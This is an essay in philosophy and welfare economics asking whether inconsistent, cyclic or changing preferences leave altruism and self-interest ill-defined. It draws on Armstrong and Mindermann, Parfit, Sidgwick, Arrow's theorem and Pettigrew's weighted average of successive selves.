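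Oliver also argues that reversals between choosing and pricing bets go mainly in one direction, which he takes as a sign that people mean what they do. But mistakes can be systematic too, as when an optical illusion misleads nearly everyone in the same way. He adds that when Sarah Lichtenstein explained people's reversals to them, most did not want to change their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results were more mixed.

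Oliver accepts that some choices are errors, as when a shop orders shoes in American sizes thinking they are British. So if Leo wants the membership only because he wrongly believes the gym has a pool, Ruth can disregard that preference. Oliver also thinks governments may sometimes protect people from manipulation, for example when a shopkeeper puts full-price biscuits beside discounted ones to make the discount look better. His argument shows that inconsistency alone is poor evidence of error, but there may be other evidence.

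### Behaviour alone does not separate wishes from mistakes

Watching Leo for longer would not be enough to give Ruth that evidence. Even if she knew what he would do in every possible situation, including that he joins gyms and then goes home, she could not deduce what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers people's goals from their behaviour, but the proof applies to any observer.

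They describe a person by two things. The goal, R, gives a score to every action in every situation. The decision procedure, p, turns goals into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and lapses. If π is everything that Leo would do, a goal and a procedure fit him when

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Ruth knows π but neither p nor R, and every goal fits. For any R, there is a procedure that produces π whatever the goal is. She can therefore suppose that Leo wants anything at all, so long as she also supposes that he is bad at getting it in the right way. Each of these pairs accounts for everything he does:

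| What Leo wants | How he decides |
|---|---|
| To be fit | Plans sensibly, but gives in when the effort is near |
| To do exactly what he does | Always does what he most wants |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed script |
| To do anything except what he does | Always does what he least wants |
| To be unfit | Mistakes his goal for its opposite, then decides as in the first row |

Most of these pairs look absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation would not let Ruth rule out the ones in the middle three rows. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the procedure on the goal produces π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. The pairs in the middle three rows add hardly anything to π, so they are about as simple as any that fit. For example, a programmer could score whatever Leo does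 as 1 and everything else as 0, and have him always take the action with the highest score.

The sensible pair in the first row is probably more complicated. It has to specify how strong each of Leo's biases is and when it operates, and people disagree about which choices are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but do not prove it. They do prove that simplicity cannot separate the first row from the last, because reversing both the goal and the procedure takes very little extra code. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair was the shortest program, but only if they already knew which pair was sensible.

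To choose between the pairs, Ruth needs assumptions about what people want or how they decide, and she can't justify these from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. A common one is that people mostly do what is best by their own standards, with random mistakes. This rules out the possibility that Leo always does what he least wants. But if Leo regularly goes home because his will is weak, an observer who makes this assumption will conclude that he dislikes exercise. Ruth could instead assume a specific bias, such as steep discounting of the near future, and estimate its strength and Leo's goals together. She could also rely on judgements that nearly everyone shares, such as that the last two digits of a social security number have nothing to do with what a keyboard is worth.

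Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to stay in the hand. She may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, and want the money, or she may have judged from Bob's manner that she will probably lose, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning shows what she wants, provided we can tell what her thoughts refer to. Even a full description of how an agent decides may not be enough. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an onlooker operates a switch, and then presses another. The switch may have overridden what the agent wanted, freed it to do what it wanted all along, or changed its tastes.

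Knowing exactly how Leo decides would not be enough either. Suppose Ruth knows that he is naive and how steeply he discounts. He might have the values in Skalse and Abate's example, or he might enjoy joining (worth 1), find exercise a slight nuisance (−1.5), and care little about its benefits (1). He behaves identically either way, because joining looks worth 1 to him beforehand and exercising looks worth −1 once he is a member. But if he stopped discounting, exercising would be worth 14 on the first set of values and −0.5 on the second, so dragging him to the gym would help him in the first case and only annoy him in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every setting they consider.

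If we take Armstrong and Mindermann's result literally, it affects every comparison. When Leo pulls his hand off a hot stove, his behaviour fits the theory that he wants to burn it but habitually does the opposite of what he wants. This would be true even if his preferences were perfectly consistent. Inconsistency makes his preferences harder to infer only because we can no longer simply assume that he chooses what he wants.

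The result also concerns what an observer can work out about preferences, whereas premise 4 concerns what preferences exist. To get from the result to premise 4, the critic has to assume that if no behaviour could reveal what Leo wants, there is nothing that he wants. An economist who identifies preferences with choices might accept this, but someone who thinks of preferences as attitudes has no reason to.

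Assumptions that we can't prove may still be very useful in practice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The researchers did not have to prove that drivers wanted to reach their destinations. But the same approach may not work for Leo's preferences about the gym, because they conflict, while few drivers have conflicting preferences about arriving.

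### Does Leo need to rank everything?

Premises 3 and 4 are each plausible, but on different readings of "ranking". People often have no complete and consistent ranking of all their options, but Ruth doesn't need one to do Leo some good. She needs only one comparison to know that the tickets would suit him better than a pair of socks. Finding the best present takes more, but it is enough that one present is at least as good for him as each of the others.

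Suppose Leo ranks the membership, the tickets, the coffee machine and the socks in that order when he is rested, and swaps the first two when he is tired. Of the six possible pairs, only membership against tickets is unsettled. Each further mood or way of asking that Ruth considers may unsettle another pair, so the number that stay settled depends on which moods and ways of asking should count and on how much people's preferences vary. Chater expects little agreement. If officials planning a road through a wood asked people what they would pay for a shorter journey, to save the wood, or to save a single tree, he thinks the valuations would probably conflict. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, by contrast, expects people's choices to have enough underlying coherence to support a useful standard of welfare.

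But the comparisons that remain may not be the most important ones. Leo may feel the same about socks in every mood, while his views on exercise or how much to save for old age change. His preferences would then fail to settle questions that could affect decades of his life.

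## Does the same argument undermine self-interest?

Suppose Ruth gives up and hands Leo the money to buy whichever present is best for him. His preferences among the gym membership, the concert tickets and the coffee machine still form a cycle. If this cycle meant that there was no best present for Ruth to find, there is none for Leo to find either, because who chooses makes no difference to what would be good for him.

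The direct argument for parity is that an egoist wants his own life to go well and an altruist wants other people's lives to go well, so both need to make sense of how well a life goes. If $w_L(x)$ is how well Leo's life goes when he gets x, then Leo tries to maximise $w_L$ when he shops for himself, and Ruth tries to maximise it when she shops for him. They both have a definite aim if Leo's preferences settle what $w_L$ is, but neither does if his preferences don't settle it and welfare consists in getting what one prefers.

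An altruist who wants to help many people at once needs a quantity of this kind for each of them. If she adds them up, her maximand is

$$W(x) = w_1(x) + w_2(x) + \dots + w_n(x),$$

and each term on the right is what one of those people would maximise as an egoist. She also needs a common scale, so that she can compare one person's gain with another's loss. Her aim could therefore be ill-defined even if everyone's self-interest were well-defined. But she would need a common scale even if everyone had perfectly consistent preferences, so this extra difficulty does not come from inconsistency.

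A critic of altruism might reply that he is more consistent than other people. His confidence would be weak evidence of this, since none of the 15 students whom Tversky asked to choose between college applicants had noticed that their choices were intransitive. If he is consistent, that shows only that some people have a definite interest, and altruists could then aim to help those people, including him.

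The egoist might say instead that he knows his own interest from the inside. This may help him to serve his interest, but only if he has a definite interest to know. It also isn't obvious that people know their interests well. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), the philosopher Robert Adams points out that we can easily recognise some things as bad for us, but that an egoist has to make much finer judgements. Adams wonders whether a moral code might guide some people to their own good more reliably than their own judgement would.

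The critic could also use one account of welfare for himself and another for everyone else, for example by measuring his own welfare by pleasure and other people's by their preferences. But if pleasure is what makes his life go well, it is hard to see why it shouldn't make Leo's life go well too.

Long before the experiments on gambles, philosophers noticed that egoists find it hard to say what their aim comes to. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick (1907) treated this as a difficulty that egoists share with utilitarians, who think we should aim at the greatest total happiness. He thought that welfare was pleasure, and he argued in his discussion of egoism that nobody can calculate pleasures precisely. When he came to utilitarianism, he referred back to that argument. He gave up neither aim, because he thought that rough estimates were still worth making as accurately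 as possible. His answer doesn't solve the present problem, because better estimates would not remove Leo's cycle.

### Sidgwick's question to the egoist

Sidgwick also raised a different doubt about egoism. People often ask utilitarians why anyone should give up his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness. Sidgwick thought egoists face a matching question about why anyone should give up enjoyment today to have more later. Suppose Leo, at thirty, would enjoy spending his savings this year but would enjoy the money more in retirement. An egoist thinks he should save it. Leo might object that his pleasures at seventy are as far from anything he feels now as Ruth's are.

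Sidgwick thought this question was hard for followers of David Hume to dismiss. Hume held that a self is only a series of connected feelings, with no permanent "I" behind them. If that is right, it is unclear why one part of a series should care more about a later part of it than about a different series. Sidgwick did not pursue the point, because people don't ordinarily think they need reasons to seek their own interest.

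He also doubted that argument could persuade an egoist who claimed only that his own happiness was his ultimate end. An egoist is easier to argue against if he adds that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because from that point of view it matters no more than anyone else's equal happiness.

### Neutral between times but not between people

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, finds two arguments in Sidgwick's question. One depends on Hume's view of the self, which Sidgwick rejected. The other depends only on an analogy between "I" and "now". When Leo decides what to do, he is asking both what *he* should do and what he should do *now*. If he may give special weight to himself because he is the one deciding, it is unclear why he may not give special weight to the present because that is when he is deciding.

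Parfit uses this likeness to compare three theories of what people have most reason to do:

| Theory | Must I give equal weight to every person? | Must I give equal weight to every time? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial benevolence | Yes | Yes |
| Self-interest theory | No | Yes |
| Present-aim theory | No | No |

Self-interest theory gives special weight to one person, the agent, but treats all times in that person's life equally, so critics can object to either part. An impartial critic may ask how Leo can reasonably take only his own point of view when he knows he is one person among many. Leo can reply that he wants to know what it is rational for him to do, not what it is rational for humanity as a whole to do. A present-aim theorist can then say that Leo wants to know what it is rational for him to do now, and can ask why his aims at seventy should bind him today. If Leo answers that a reason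 keeps its force at every time, the impartial critic can ask why it doesn't also keep its force for every person.

Parfit calls the present-aim theorist's side of this argument the Appeal to Full Relativity. Its modest form is that if reasons can be relative to a person, they can also be relative to a person at a particular time. Its bolder form is that reasons must be relative to both person and time, or to neither. An egoist believes he can rationally ignore desires that are not his. If the bolder form is right, he should also accept that he can now rationally ignore desires that are not his now. But he would then be giving up self-interest theory, which requires him to count what he will want later.

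Favouring oneself and favouring the present feel alike. Parfit gives the example of someone doing a ghastly job. He may know that somebody has to do it, but wish that it were not him. He may also know that he has to do it sooner or later, but wish that he were not doing it now.

Taken literally, however, Sidgwick's comparison can make the present-aim theory look much worse than it is. Sidgwick asked about a present pleasure, which suggests a view on which only the quality of my present experience matters. Parfit imagines being in agony that will end for good in a minute. He can press a button that stops it at once, but then it will return a few minutes later and last for fifty years. Someone who cared only about his present experience would press the button, and Parfit calls this view absurd. The present-aim theory is different because my present desires need not be about the present. Even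 while in agony, nearly anyone would very much want to avoid fifty more years of it.

### Values and desires that change

Self-interest theory has trouble when people's values change over the years, even if those values are consistent at every moment. Parfit quotes a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel about a young man who cares about sex, risk and strong feelings, but expects to care in twenty years about status, money and a quiet life. The young man thinks his later values will be worthless, so he does not see this as a mere change of taste, like coming to enjoy olives.

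Suppose what is best for a self-interested person is whatever best fulfils his desires over his whole life. He must then give his later values as much weight as his present ones, except to allow for the chance that he has predicted them wrongly. For example, he may have to refuse to sign a petition now because it could embarrass him when he is middle-aged and conservative. Parfit thinks it is clearly irrational to give values one believes to be contemptible the same weight as values one believes to be justified.

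The young man might wonder whether he will be wiser at forty-five. Parfit replies that if the young man believes a particular later value will be better justified than his present one, he has in effect already changed his mind. He might also worry, more generally, that it is arrogant to assume he happens to be right at this age. But that worry gives him as much reason to listen to the many other thoughtful people who disagree with him as to his older self. Parfit concludes that self-interest theory occupies "an indefensible mid-way position".

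In his other main example, which is about past desires, Parfit supposes that he has worked for fifty years to save Venice and has paid regularly into a fund to preserve it. His two strongest desires are that Venice survives and that he is one of the people who save it. He wants both to happen even if he later stops caring about them. Then he develops a new passion and no longer cares about Venice. He has to decide whether he still has a reason to pay into the fund.

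Suppose we score each desire by multiplying its strength by the number of years he has it. His desire to save Venice has a strength of 8 and lasts fifty years, while his new passion has a strength of 10 and lasts the five years he has left. If all his desires count, continuing to pay scores 400 and spending the money on his new passion scores 50. If only his present and future desires count, continuing to pay scores 0 and stopping scores 50. So an egoist who counts every desire must say that it would be irrational for him to stop paying, although he doesn't want to pay and never will again.

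An egoist could say that people may ignore a past desire if they lost it by changing their minds about what is worth wanting. This covers some cases, but Parfit gives an example from his own life that it does not cover. From the age of seven until he was 24, he most wanted to be a poet, even if he later came to prefer another career. He lost this desire without deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. Yet most of us would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems.

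If the egoist decides instead that past desires don't count because they are past, he has accepted that it can matter when a person has a desire. He must then explain why future desires should count as much as present ones. One possible explanation is that a future desire can still leave a person satisfied or frustrated, whereas Parfit will feel nothing either way about his lost wish to be a poet. But this explanation depends on how people will feel, rather than simply on whether they get what they want.

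Both examples are aimed at egoists who think welfare depends on the fulfilment of desires. An egoist who thinks welfare is pleasure can treat the young man's later values as evidence of what he will enjoy, without giving the values themselves any weight. Such an egoist also cannot improve anyone's past experiences, so he has no reason to keep paying to save Venice just because someone once wanted to.

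### Authority and definition

Sidgwick and Parfit question whether people always have most reason to do what is best for themselves, but they mostly take for granted that something can be best for a person. When Sidgwick asks why anyone should give up a present pleasure for a greater future one, he assumes that one pleasure can be greater than another. Parfit describes a man who chooses a painful death to save several strangers, knowing that it will be worse for him. The man could not know this if his self-interest were undefined. Parfit accepts that what is best for a person can be unclear, but he doesn't treat this as an objection to the concept of self-interest.

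So their arguments do not directly support the claim that inconsistent preferences leave self-interest undefined. If Parfit is right, Leo may have a definite interest and still have good reason to do something else. The critic's argument about inconsistency, if correct, implies instead that Leo may have no definite interest to pursue or neglect.

But the Venice example also raises a problem for the definition. Counting the old man's past desires reverses the conclusion about what would be best for him, and his desires don't settle whether to count them. This problem would remain even if his preferences were transitive on every day of his life, and a friend who wanted to do what was best for him would face it too. Egoists as well as altruists therefore have to decide how to combine a person's successive preferences.

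An egoist does have an answer to some reversals. Leo joins the gym and then goes home because he discounts whatever lies ahead. If we give every time equal weight, and simply add up the costs of joining and exercising and the later benefits, the plan is worth

$$-1 - 16 + 30 = 13,$$

and it is worth this whenever we ask. Parfit holds that all plausible theories of self-interest give equal weight to every part of a person's life, so an egoist can say that Leo should go to the gym. But Ruth can use the same sum and reach the same answer, since nothing in it depends on who is doing the adding. And neither of them found the equal weights in Leo's own preferences, because he discounts the future both before and after he joins.

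Applied here, Sidgwick and Parfit's arguments mainly challenge the idea that self-interest avoids the problem facing altruism. A person's preferences at thirty and at seventy can conflict as much as two people's preferences, so a critic who gives up on altruism because people's preferences conflict can't assume that he has a single, settled interest of his own. If conflict makes an aim ill-defined, he needs to explain why conflict within a life is less of a problem than conflict between lives.

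### Does the egoist owe an explanation?

Adams thinks Parfit demands too much here. He agrees that self-interest theory is false, and he accepts Parfit's simplest argument against it, that caring most about other people, or about achieving something, can be just as rational as caring most about one's own good. But he doesn't see why people who find self-interest theory plausible should need a special argument for treating persons differently from times, since every theory treats some differences as important without proving that they are. Parfit, for example, gives weight to whether an experience is painful and presumably none to whether it smells of eucalyptus, without arguing for this.

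Adams is right that arguments have to stop somewhere. An egoist may find it obvious that his own future matters to him in a way that a stranger's doesn't, just as Parfit finds it obvious that pain matters. If so, Parfit's appeal to full relativity will not persuade him. But an altruist may find it equally obvious that a stranger's pain matters, so this reply protects self-interest theory but gives no reason to reject altruism. It also doesn't weaken the direct argument for parity. However strongly Leo feels that his own future matters most, he cannot work out from that feeling which of three presents is best for it.

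Temkin (2015), in *Rationality with respect to people, places, and times*, raises a different question, which is whether persons and times really are alike. He argues that we should sometimes give people priority over times, and sometimes times priority over people. He gives a worked example in a later article, *Neutrality and the Relations between Different Possible Locations of the Good* (2019). Imagine a world that starts with three people and in which the population triples every day, forever. Each person lives for 100 years. In outcome A, each newcomer has one bad day, followed by good days for the rest of his life. In outcome B, each newcomer has one good day, followed by bad days for the rest of his life. One of the first three people is an exception, who has only good days in A and only bad days in B. The first three days go like this:

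| Day | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 person has a good day, 2 have a bad day | 1 person has a bad day, 2 have a good day |
| 2 | 3 have a good day, 6 have a bad day | 3 have a bad day, 6 have a good day |
| 3 | 9 have a good day, 18 have a bad day | 9 have a bad day, 18 have a good day |

Every day in A, twice as many people have a bad day as a good one. In B the ratio is reversed, so B is better if we compare the outcomes day by day. But the same people exist in both outcomes, and every one of them has a far better life in A. So we can't hold both that an outcome is better if it is better at every time and that it is better if it is better for every person. Temkin thinks A is clearly better, and that here we should give people priority over times.

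The conflict depends on the population growing forever. If the world ended after ten days, two-thirds of everyone who had ever lived in A would have lived for only one bad day, so A would no longer be better for every person. Temkin's example therefore shows that persons and times are not interchangeable in every case, but it is little help in deciding how to weigh them in an ordinary life.

An egoist cannot use this result to explain why he is neutral between times but not between people, because Temkin's principle about persons treats them all alike and so permits nobody to favour himself. Parfit could also accept the result, since he claims only that "I" and "now" play similar roles in deciding what to do, and says that times do not otherwise resemble people.

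### Can the critic rely on what he wants now?

A critic who gives up on self-interest might say that he will do whatever best fulfils his present aims. This present-aim theory avoids some of the trouble. The young man and the old man who used to love Venice both know what they want now, and their earlier and later desires don't matter unless they care about them now. The theory also gives a definite answer in Leo's case. He should turn down the gym membership if he foresees that he wouldn't exercise, and go home if he has already joined.

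Cycles are harder, and much depends on the dispute about Tversky's experiments. If Regenwetter and colleagues are right, people who seem to have cyclic preferences may have a transitive ranking at every moment, but not always the same one. Each choice would then have a best option by the person's ranking at the time. The present-aim theory would have an advantage over self-interest theory, since it would not need to combine these rankings. But if Alós-Ferrer and colleagues are right, some people's preferences really are cyclic, and a person may have all three preferences in a cycle at once, in which case, whatever he chooses, he would now rather have something else.

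Parfit's own version of the present-aim theory allows for this. He holds that a set of desires can be irrational even if no single desire in it is, as when someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. On his version, people have most reason to do what best fulfils their desires only if their set of desires is not irrational, so the theory does not determine what someone with such a cycle should do. That person could restore an order by dropping one of the three preferences, but each may be sensible taken alone, and the best option depends on which one they drop.

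Another version of the theory replaces what people want with what they would want if they knew the facts, thought clearly, and were free from distorting influences. This would remove some cycles but perhaps not all, since many people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment left a conflict unresolved after seeing it.

Context-dependent preferences create a different problem for the present-aim theory. Leo may pick the membership or reject it, depending on how Ruth words the question. She can ask only one question at a time, so he may always have a definite present preference. But different wording would then change what he has most reason to do. And if Chater is right that people often have no preference until someone asks, Leo may have no present aim to consult when he shops alone.

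Even where the present-aim theory settles what someone should do, it doesn't give the critic a reason to reject altruism, because people's present aims include helping others. Parfit's man who dies to save several strangers is doing what he most wants to do. If Ruth now most wants to do what is best for Leo, then on the simplest version of the theory she has most reason to do it, and she still needs to know what is best for him.

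An altruist could make the same retreat as the critic. Ruth could try to give Leo whatever he most wants now, instead of trying to make his whole life go well. There may be good objections to this, since what he wants now may be bad for him later. But if Leo's present wants are definite enough for him to act on, they are definite enough for Ruth to try to satisfy.

### How much the parity objection shows

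An argument proves too much if it would also establish something that the person using it rejects. The critic of altruism believes that altruism has no well-defined aim because people are inconsistent, but that self-interest has one. The direct argument rules out this combination if he uses the same account of welfare for himself as for others and doesn't claim to be unusually consistent. He can still believe that both aims are well-defined, or that neither is.

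The parity objection therefore removes one reason for preferring egoism to altruism, but it gives no reason for preferring altruism and does not show that either aim is well-defined. If a grocer's only scale is broken, a customer has no reason to trust the weight of the apples more than the weight of the pears, but both weights are still unreliable. The critic may also have other reasons for egoism. He might think that he has no obligations to strangers, and inconsistent preferences do not count against that view.

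The parity objection also has less force against Chater, who accepts that utility is not well-defined for individuals and so can grant that his argument threatens self-interest as well as public policy. It works best against someone who is sure that he has interests of his own. To keep that belief, he must reject one of the premises of the argument against altruism, but the objection does not help him decide which one is false.

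## Is it easier to combine one person's conflicting preferences than those of many people?

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The three candidates differed in intelligence, looks and wealth:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
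| y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Candidate x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and looks, and z beats x on looks and wealth. A student who always chose the candidate who was better on more criteria would therefore choose x over y, y over z and z over x, and 17 of the 62 students did. If every student had tossed a coin for each pair, only about eight would have made these choices, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the result, though Tversky did not regard it as conclusive. May concluded that in many economic situations no utility function describes people's preferences even approximately.

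Each criterion gives a consistent ranking of the three candidates. The cycle appears only when those rankings are combined by vote. Three citizens with the same rankings would produce the same cycle in an election, a problem economists have studied closely. If they had found a good way to combine conflicting rankings, Leo could use it on his own criteria, or on his preferences at different ages. The claim that people's preferences supply no ranking would then be false, and Ruth could use Leo's combined ranking to choose his present.

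### Arrow's theorem

Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two voters and three options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

1. The rule works for every combination of rankings that the voters might have, and always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
2. If every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
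3. No voter is a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever the others want.
4. The combined ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two, and not on where they place any other option.

Familiar rules each break one of the conditions. Majority voting can produce a cycle, as May's table shows, so it breaks the first. A rule that always gives the same ranking, whatever the voters think, breaks the second. Copying one voter's ranking breaks the third. The Borda count avoids the cycle but breaks the fourth. It gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, May's candidates tie at six points each.

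The proof of Arrow's theorem doesn't require the voters to be people. Steedman and Krause (1986) applied the theorem to a single decision-taker in an essay named after Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questioned the common assumption that theories of individual choice face far fewer problems than theories of collective choice. Binder (2019), in *Plural Identities and Preference Formation*, asked when someone with several conflicting values or identities can form one transitive preference from them. If Arrow's conditions are as reasonable for one person's criteria or successive selves as they are for citizens, Leo has no acceptable way to combine his conflicting preferences. But some of the conditions are less compelling when applied within one person.

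### Which conditions can one person give up?

A voting system has to cope with whatever citizens think, but Leo's selves may disagree in more orderly ways. Suppose that at twenty he wants a job with a lot of travel, at forty he wants less and at sixty hardly any, and that at each age he likes a job less the further it is from his ideal. A majority vote among these three selves can't produce a cycle, because the forty-year-old's ideal beats every other job and the rest can be ranked consistently below it. Binder describes a different restriction, on how far a person's values overlap, that also guarantees a transitive result. But Binder also says the procedure should work for people with different combinations of values, which is a reason not to rely on such restrictions. May's criteria, for example, don't satisfy them.

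The other half of the first condition, that the result must be a complete and transitive ranking, seems more important for a person than for a society. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had treated society as if it were an agent with preferences of its own, which voting and markets don't require. Levi (1982) notes in *Conflict and Social Agency* that one could reply by accepting that groups are sometimes agents. Buchanan's objection doesn't help Leo, because he clearly is an agent. He might manage with an incomplete ranking, but he still has to avoid cycles to have a best option.

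The second condition looks the safest, since it applies only when everyone agrees. Even so, Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, describes a man for whom it gives the wrong advice. If he marries, he will hate his life, but he will think that being single would be even worse. If he stays single, he will love his life, but he will think that marriage would be even better. We might score the two lives like this:

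| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| His view if he marries | −5 | −10 |
| His view if he stays single | 8 | 5 |

Both future selves prefer marriage, so if they are the voters, the combined ranking has to favour it. Yet Bykvist thinks the prudent choice for the man is obviously to stay single. In his view, how someone would have felt about a life he never leads doesn't matter. That leaves only the −5 the man would get if he married and the 5 he would get if he stayed single.

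Dictatorship is wrong in politics partly because it is unfair to everyone else. But a criterion can't be treated unfairly, so there is nothing unjust about a student ranking partners by intelligence alone. It may be foolish, since she would have to choose a slightly more intelligent partner over one who was far better in every other way.

The present-aim theory comes close to making a person's current self a dictator over her past and future selves. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that she would then never set aside her present values for her future ones unless doing so served the present ones. He also rejects the opposite rule, that people should change their values whenever the new ones would be easier to satisfy.

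Pettigrew finds the fourth condition implausible within a person. He imagines two people who are each choosing among five careers. Each has a current self and two possible future selves, who are equally likely. Every self gives five points to its favourite career and one to its least favourite, and the current self counts for half of the total. These are the points for two of the careers:

| | First person: police | First person: librarian | Second person: police | Second person: librarian |
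|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Possible future self A | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Possible future self B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted average | 4.25 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.25 |

Each person's current self prefers the police, while both future selves prefer the library. The fourth condition therefore requires the same choice for both people, but under the points system the first becomes a librarian and the second a police officer. The different results seem reasonable, because the first person's current self ranks being a librarian second out of five and the second person's ranks it last, which suggests that the second person would give up much more by becoming one.

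In elections, voters can abuse the Borda count by pretending to dislike a strong rival to their favourite. Pettigrew replies that this problem doesn't arise within a person, because the points depend on what each self really prefers, not on what it reports. At worst, the first person's current self could make itself truly dislike libraries to secure a career in the police.

The Borda count has a more serious drawback for Leo, which is that its verdict depends on careers neither person takes. If the other three careers disappeared, each self would rank only two, and the police and the library would tie for both people. Someone who follows this rule will therefore have context-dependent preferences, which are part of what Leo was trying to get rid of.

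### Is it easier to compare strengths of desire within a life?

The points were a rough substitute for information about how much each self cares. If we had that information, we could add up the strengths of their preferences, and Arrow's theorem would no longer apply, because it covers only rules that use rankings alone. The usual difficulty is that nobody knows how to compare the strength of one person's desire with another's.

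One person's criteria are easier to compare. A student can ask herself how much wealth she would give up for a better-looking partner, and her answer gives an exchange rate between wealth and looks. She can't compare her preferences with a stranger's this way, because she has access only to her own. But her answer may not be stable. If the last two digits of a social security number can change what people will pay for a keyboard, the way a friend phrases the question may well change her answer.

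Comparing successive selves is harder, since Leo is never thirty and seventy at once. Suppose that at thirty he prefers spending his savings by 2 points, and at seventy he would have preferred to keep them by 1 point. The total favours spending. But if the points only record what each self would choose, including between gambles, we can multiply all the older Leo's points by ten without changing any of his choices. The total then favours keeping the money. We could put the selves on a common scale by giving each one's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, but then a self who hardly minds what happens would count as much as one who cares desperately.

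Leo has an advantage over two strangers because at seventy he can remember how badly he wanted to travel at thirty, though his memory may be poor. But at thirty he can only guess what he will want later, and his older sister might guess better. The philosophers L. A. Paul and Sarah Moss doubt that people can adequately predict how an experience will change their outlook. So combining one person's criteria at a given moment is probably easier than combining several people's preferences, but the advantage is much smaller for selves forty years apart.

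Combining one person's preferences also seems easier because the person who makes a sacrifice can be the one who benefits. If Leo goes without something at thirty and benefits at seventy, he is rewarded for his sacrifice, whereas he gets nothing in return if Ruth benefits instead. But Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, argue that before we decide which of a person's selves should have authority, we need to know what makes them all the same person. They review the main philosophical theories of personal identity and find no consensus.

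### Present bias and the long-run view

Economists have a simple model of a conflict between selves only a day apart. Suppose Leo counts every delayed reward at half its value, however long the delay. If $r_0$ is what he gets today and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are what he gets on later days, he values the whole series at

$$r_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots).$$

Suppose a man halves the value of any reward he can't have immediately. On Friday he can take a reward worth 10 or wait until Saturday for one worth 15. He takes the 10, because the 15 is worth only 7.5 to him. On Thursday he would have chosen to wait, because neither reward was immediate, so he would have valued them at 5 and 7.5.

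This pattern is called present bias. One proposal is to measure Leo's welfare by his long-run view. This replaces the half in the formula with 1, so waiting is better for him whichever day we ask. Mitrouchev and Buonomo report that behavioural economists often divide a person into a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer, and assume that the planner should have authority.

The long-run view is already partly Leo's own. On any day, he favours only that day and gives equal weight to all the days after it. He is like a judge who is fair except in cases involving her own family, and it seems sensible to trust her judgement in the other cases.

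The objection is that this favours one self over the other. Mitrouchev and Buonomo quote Sunstein, who points out that what the doer does may be one of the best experiences of a person's life, even if the person would have chosen otherwise beforehand and regrets it afterwards. He asks why the person's views before and after should have more authority than their view at the time. Thursday's Leo wants a wait that Friday's Leo would have to endure.

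Dold and Schubert (2018), in *Toward A Behavioral Foundation of Normative Economics*, raise a doubt like Oliver's about smokers who say they want to quit. They see no reason to favour the long-term self without a further argument about what matters.

Hédoin (2015), in *Normative Economics and Paternalism*, suggests that we can understand paternalism as giving some of a person's selves more weight than others. In Leo's case, the result depends on those weights. On Thursday he prefers waiting by 2.5, and on Friday he prefers not waiting by 2.5. If the two selves count equally, their preferences cancel out, so the slightest extra weight on either decides the result. Hédoin worries that once we treat a person as a collection of selves to weigh, we overlook the person, whose freedom to decide was the reason for objecting to paternalism.

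It would be better to break the tie by adding up what each day receives, as the egoist did with the gym, than by counting Leo's preferences on more days. Leo would also have preferred to wait if we had asked him on Tuesday or Wednesday, so a majority of his selves favour waiting. But those earlier selves receive neither reward, and if Leo first heard about the choice on Friday morning, they never had a view about it. Adding up the rewards also favours waiting, since 15 on Saturday outweighs 10 on Friday, but this works only if we can measure the rewards' value separately from Leo's conflicting rankings of them.

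Economists could also avoid taking sides by calling one option better only when all of a person's selves prefer it. Some proposals for measuring welfare from choices use this rule, but it doesn't determine whether Leo should wait.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew came to this subject through his own decision about whether to adopt a child, which he had struggled with for over a decade. A child would leave him less time for his friends. He would dislike that given his current values, but he had seen other people's values change when they became parents. He proposes that in such cases a person should treat their past, present and future selves as a group, and choose by a weighted average of its members' values.

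If $u_i(o)$ is how highly self $i$ values an outcome $o$, the value of the outcome for the whole person is

$$U(o) = a_1u_1(o) + a_2u_2(o) + \dots + a_nu_n(o),$$

where the weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ add up to 1. The future selves in the sum are the ones that the person would have in that outcome. If they aren't sure which outcome an action will bring, they multiply the value of each outcome by its current probability, in their own judgement, and add up the results.

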